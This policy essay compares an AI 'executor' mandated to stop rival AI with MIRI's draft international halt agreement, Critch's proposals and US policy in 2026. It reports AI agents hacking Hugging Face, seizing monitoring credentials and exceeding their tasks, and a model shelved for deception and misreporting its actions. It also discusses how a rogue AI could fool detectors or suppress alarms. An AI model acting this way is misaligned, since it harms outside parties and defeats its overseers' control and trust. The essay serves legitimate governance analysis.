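OpenAI's agents had no mandate, and they couldn't silence the people who discovered them. Hugging Face locked them out and published a warning, and OpenAI shut them down. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the experimental model. By then, the agents had gained considerable control over some of OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, less than three hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert, they obtained some of the tool's credentials. Responders began stopping the tests about three hours after that.

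If the agents had been working for an executor instead, its mandate against rival AI might well have covered Hugging Face, which distributes AI models to anyone who wants them. The operators might have ordered the break-in themselves, so they would have had to find out whether the executor had attacked the right part of the company for the right reason. If the executor had disabled Hugging Face's computers, as its orders might have required, the company could still have complained, but it might have lost the records that allowed OpenAI to confirm the connection within a day.

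A defender of the mandate could answer that no sensible operator would run an executor under test conditions. OpenAI gives its customers protections through the software and instructions of its commercial products. It reports that, in a test it created after the breach, these could reduce a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. The company also tried a second AI that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but a reduction this large is hard to dismiss.

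But an executor would have to work without some of these protections. A filter that blocks cyberattacks would stop it from doing its job, and an instruction to stay out of other people's systems would contradict its orders. The operators could write a narrower rule that allowed attacks only on rivals, but that rule would depend on how the executor defined a rival, and an error in that definition is one of the faults the protections are supposed to contain. A reviewing AI might still help if it had a better definition and could block an attack that the executor considered urgent.

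In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents gave this warning by accident. They were able to break into a well-defended company, but they carelessly caused a breakdown at their own because they were thinking about graders and not about the people who might switch them off.

### A model that OpenAI shelved

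On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to reach the public in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone.

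These faults are important in an executor, and OpenAI found them without a rival, victim or government pointing them out. It also acted on what it found, although it had planned to launch the model within weeks. The case is evidence against the claim that operators can't or won't catch their own AI's errors.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave reasons for the decision that suggest such faults can easily accompany improvements. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, but didn't meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what it had done. In the July tests, the agents that worked longest were also the most likely to join the message board. An executor would need to be very persistent because rivals would keep trying to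 hide from it, so its operators might be reluctant to train persistence away.

The case is weaker evidence about subtle misalignment, because tests caught the fault. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A fault that didn't affect those two results might have reached the public. OpenAI trained and tested the experimental model behind the July breach for months before anyone there understood what it was inclined to do.

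External checks may also have made the internal ones stricter. By September, OpenAI had spent two months explaining the Hugging Face breach to the public and was reviewing its newer models for further incidents. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. It's hard to know whether the same test results would have prevented a launch in June, when staff on call saw no need to stop a test whose agents were already attacking OpenAI's own systems.

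OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month, and nobody thought a delay would let a rival destroy the world. Operators with an executor ready to launch might believe that it would. If their AI did slightly worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, they would have to weigh those results against the danger they had built it to prevent, and the results might not be enough to make them wait.

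## A halt enforced by governments: MIRI's draft agreement

Operators under that kind of pressure would have more time to investigate their AI if governments had already halted all AI development, including theirs. Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would enforce such a halt without a superhuman AI. The draft helps separate the danger of stopping AI development from the danger of giving that job to an AI whose goals nobody has verified, which the earlier cases combine.

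MIRI had already compared four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In a halt, governments jointly stop work on frontier AI. In a US national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain sole control over AI development worldwide, which amounts to a mandate with the government as operator. "Light touch" is close to the present situation. Under "threat of sabotage", countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to wreck it.

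| | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI rates the risk of losing control as low under the halt and high under the national project, though both would stop other people's AI. These ratings come from researchers who favour a halt. Much of the difference comes from the national project building a powerful AI at all, whatever the government then does with it.

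### Limits on training, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer makes. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²², they would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would have banned it.

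The draft also requires owners of large groups of AI chips to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so illegal training on a smaller group would be very slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every group above the limit.

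Limits on chips wouldn't stay effective without limits on research. According to the draft, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. MIRI would therefore ban research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread over many small sites, and into better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

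### How states would enforce the limits

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might later join, and a technical body would work under it. People would do most of the monitoring. Inspectors would work at data centres, intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones, and officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If the Council ordered an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

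Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a state could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat was gone. Critch also lists hacking and destroying hardware as ways an AI company might attack its competitors. A halt could therefore be as violent as a pivotal act, though the two differ in who decides to use force and whether anyone can restrain them.

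### Which external checks survive

Rival developers would lose most of their ability to check anyone, as they would under an executor. MIRI's draft presumes that any unauthorised project above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the coalition would treat a careful laboratory like a reckless one. It would also monitor where former AI researchers work. But these developers would have fewer faults to find, because nobody could legally run a superhuman system.

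Investigators would also have no new, stronger AI to help them, though they could use the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Lacking stronger AI would matter most if somebody cheated and succeeded, because the halt would have kept the countries that obeyed it too far behind to prepare a defence.

Governments, especially the two on the Council, keep much more power than they would under an executor. Each of those two keeps its armed forces, its intelligence agencies and a veto over the technical body, which must share everything it learns with both. If American officials began to count hospital computers as AI projects, China could see this and object. The head of the technical body may change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, whereas an executor's mistake would not lapse automatically.

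Other countries have weaker protection. They can raise a dispute, and the country they accuse has five days to explain itself, but the Council decides the dispute and can amend the agreement without their votes. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice, surrender its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and accept that others may still attack it if it starts building superintelligence. The Council's own members are harder to check. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Council, so either member could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its spies.

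Only states can open a dispute, so a hospital that lost its computers would have to persuade its government to open one. In a democracy it could also go to court or to the newspapers. Officials might ignore the hospital, but they wouldn't control every computer network it could use to publicize its complaint.

These checks would have to catch errors such as an overly broad definition of AI. MIRI's researchers say that the draft's definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. An executor with that definition might enforce it and resist any change. Under the agreement, researchers could ask the technical body to clarify what the research ban covers, and governments could amend the definition of AI.

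### Critch's shared process

Critch drew a similar distinction in 2022 in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses, since these would do less collateral damage than explosives. He objects only to AGI developers planning to build such devices, because their competitors would rush.

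*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* applies the distinction to Critch's "immune system" for the world's computers. If one institution imposed the system, that would be a pivotal act. Reaching the same result would be a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the pulse devices and others installed them in their own territories. Critch considers the process safer because it can change the world one piece at a time, and he thinks it is more practical because it doesn't require a laboratory staffed by people willing to attack everyone else. He admits that it would raise many coordination problems and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

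Sharing the work doesn't solve the problem of recognising a rogue AI. One commenter argued that any system able to recognise one would be complex and need frequent updates, so a clever AI could probably hack it. The AI might suppress the alarm until it had shielded some computers, or send a false signal that the devices had fired. Another commenter replied that engineers can make equipment effectively impossible to hack by using unchangeable code and very few outside connections. But a detector that needs information from everywhere would be difficult to build that way. The second commenter also worried about false alarms, comparing the pulse devices to missiles and asking what would happen if the system flagged a computer in China or Russia.

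MIRI's researchers mention two emergency tools that leave the decision to people, though neither is in the text of the agreement. The United States and China could each install a switch in the other's data centres to permanently disable the chips. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. A government could still use these tools wrongly, but it would have to answer to other governments.

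### Whether a halt would hold

States may never agree to this, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far beyond the risk governments accept from nuclear power stations. They also describe a gradual route that starts with shared information and secure channels between American and Chinese officials. One commenter on Critch's argument had heard people suggest a campaign against gain-of-function research as practice, but warned that a clumsy attempt to regulate AI could turn one political party against the idea.

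States that do agree may cheat or leave. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Satellites can easily spot large data centres by their size, heat and power lines, but a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. MIRI hopes that whistleblowers would expose some of these projects, and that most researchers would rather obey the law.

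A halt that stops only some rival development might still be safer than a competent executor. In the invented figures used earlier for a mandate, the executor had a 0.18 chance of causing a catastrophe and removed all the danger from rivals. Suppose unstopped rivals would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.5. A halt without an executor is then safer if it leaves less than 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36 of that danger, so it has to remove about two thirds of it. If the probability is 0.9, the halt has to remove four fifths. The calculation leaves out the harm that human enforcers might do.

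Governments enforcing a halt might do a good deal of harm. A state could bomb the wrong building, or use the monitoring of researchers to persecute its critics. MIRI's own table rates the risk of lasting bad government under a halt as medium. MIRI's draft argues that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. The draft also proposes narrow powers, public explanations and control by several countries. This is a good answer to someone who prefers the race, but it is less reassuring to a small country that the Council has treated unfairly, because the Council reviews the use of force and a member could presumably veto a finding against itself. Still, the Council's members are governments with opposing interests, and their leaders eventually die or lose power.

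### How the executor could come back

Human inspectors might not be able to keep up with the monitoring data. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors to monitor nuclear sites, and data centres would produce far more information to check. The agreement allows automated monitoring, particularly at sensitive sites where foreign inspectors would have less access. It also allows devices that let the Council switch off chips remotely. Officials could begin by having an AI sort the data, then trust it to identify violations, and finally let it disable chips itself because waiting for a person took too long. They would then have an executor without having decided to build one. Turchin's narrow AI police would be an early stage of this process.

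MIRI's main defence is to start the halt early. Inspectors can check fairly easily that nobody is training a large new model, but it is much harder to check that a capable model already in use isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models were probably too weak for this to matter much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI went on improving before a halt began. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the problem is now harder than the one they described.

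Two of the agreement's rules make a return to an executor less likely. When inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must turn them off, so failed monitoring leads to less computing instead of a stronger monitor. The training limits would also apply to the monitoring AI. However, the technical body may permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities it considers safe, unless a Council member objects. An AI that is better at finding cheats might seem an obvious candidate for this exception, especially if the alternative was to turn off chips that businesses depended on.

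### Policy in late 2026

By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for slower progress, but governments had not agreed to anything close to a halt. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Wijk and colleagues could investigate only after the attack on Hugging Face, but an evaluator already inside OpenAI in May might have asked about the agents' message board before it.

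On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team test whether that monitoring works, brings in an independent auditor, and appoints a board committee to make sure that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

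The accord is nearly the opposite of a mandate, because it lets every rival keep operating and adds an external check to each. That check is fairly weak if a company can choose its own auditor and the terms of the audit. The accord also does nothing to stop any company, inside or outside it, from building a dangerous AI. MIRI would presumably class it as "light touch", a category its table rates as high risk for loss of control.

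The administration has since begun to fill in the details. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the count starts from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to hold their first compliance reviews by the same date.
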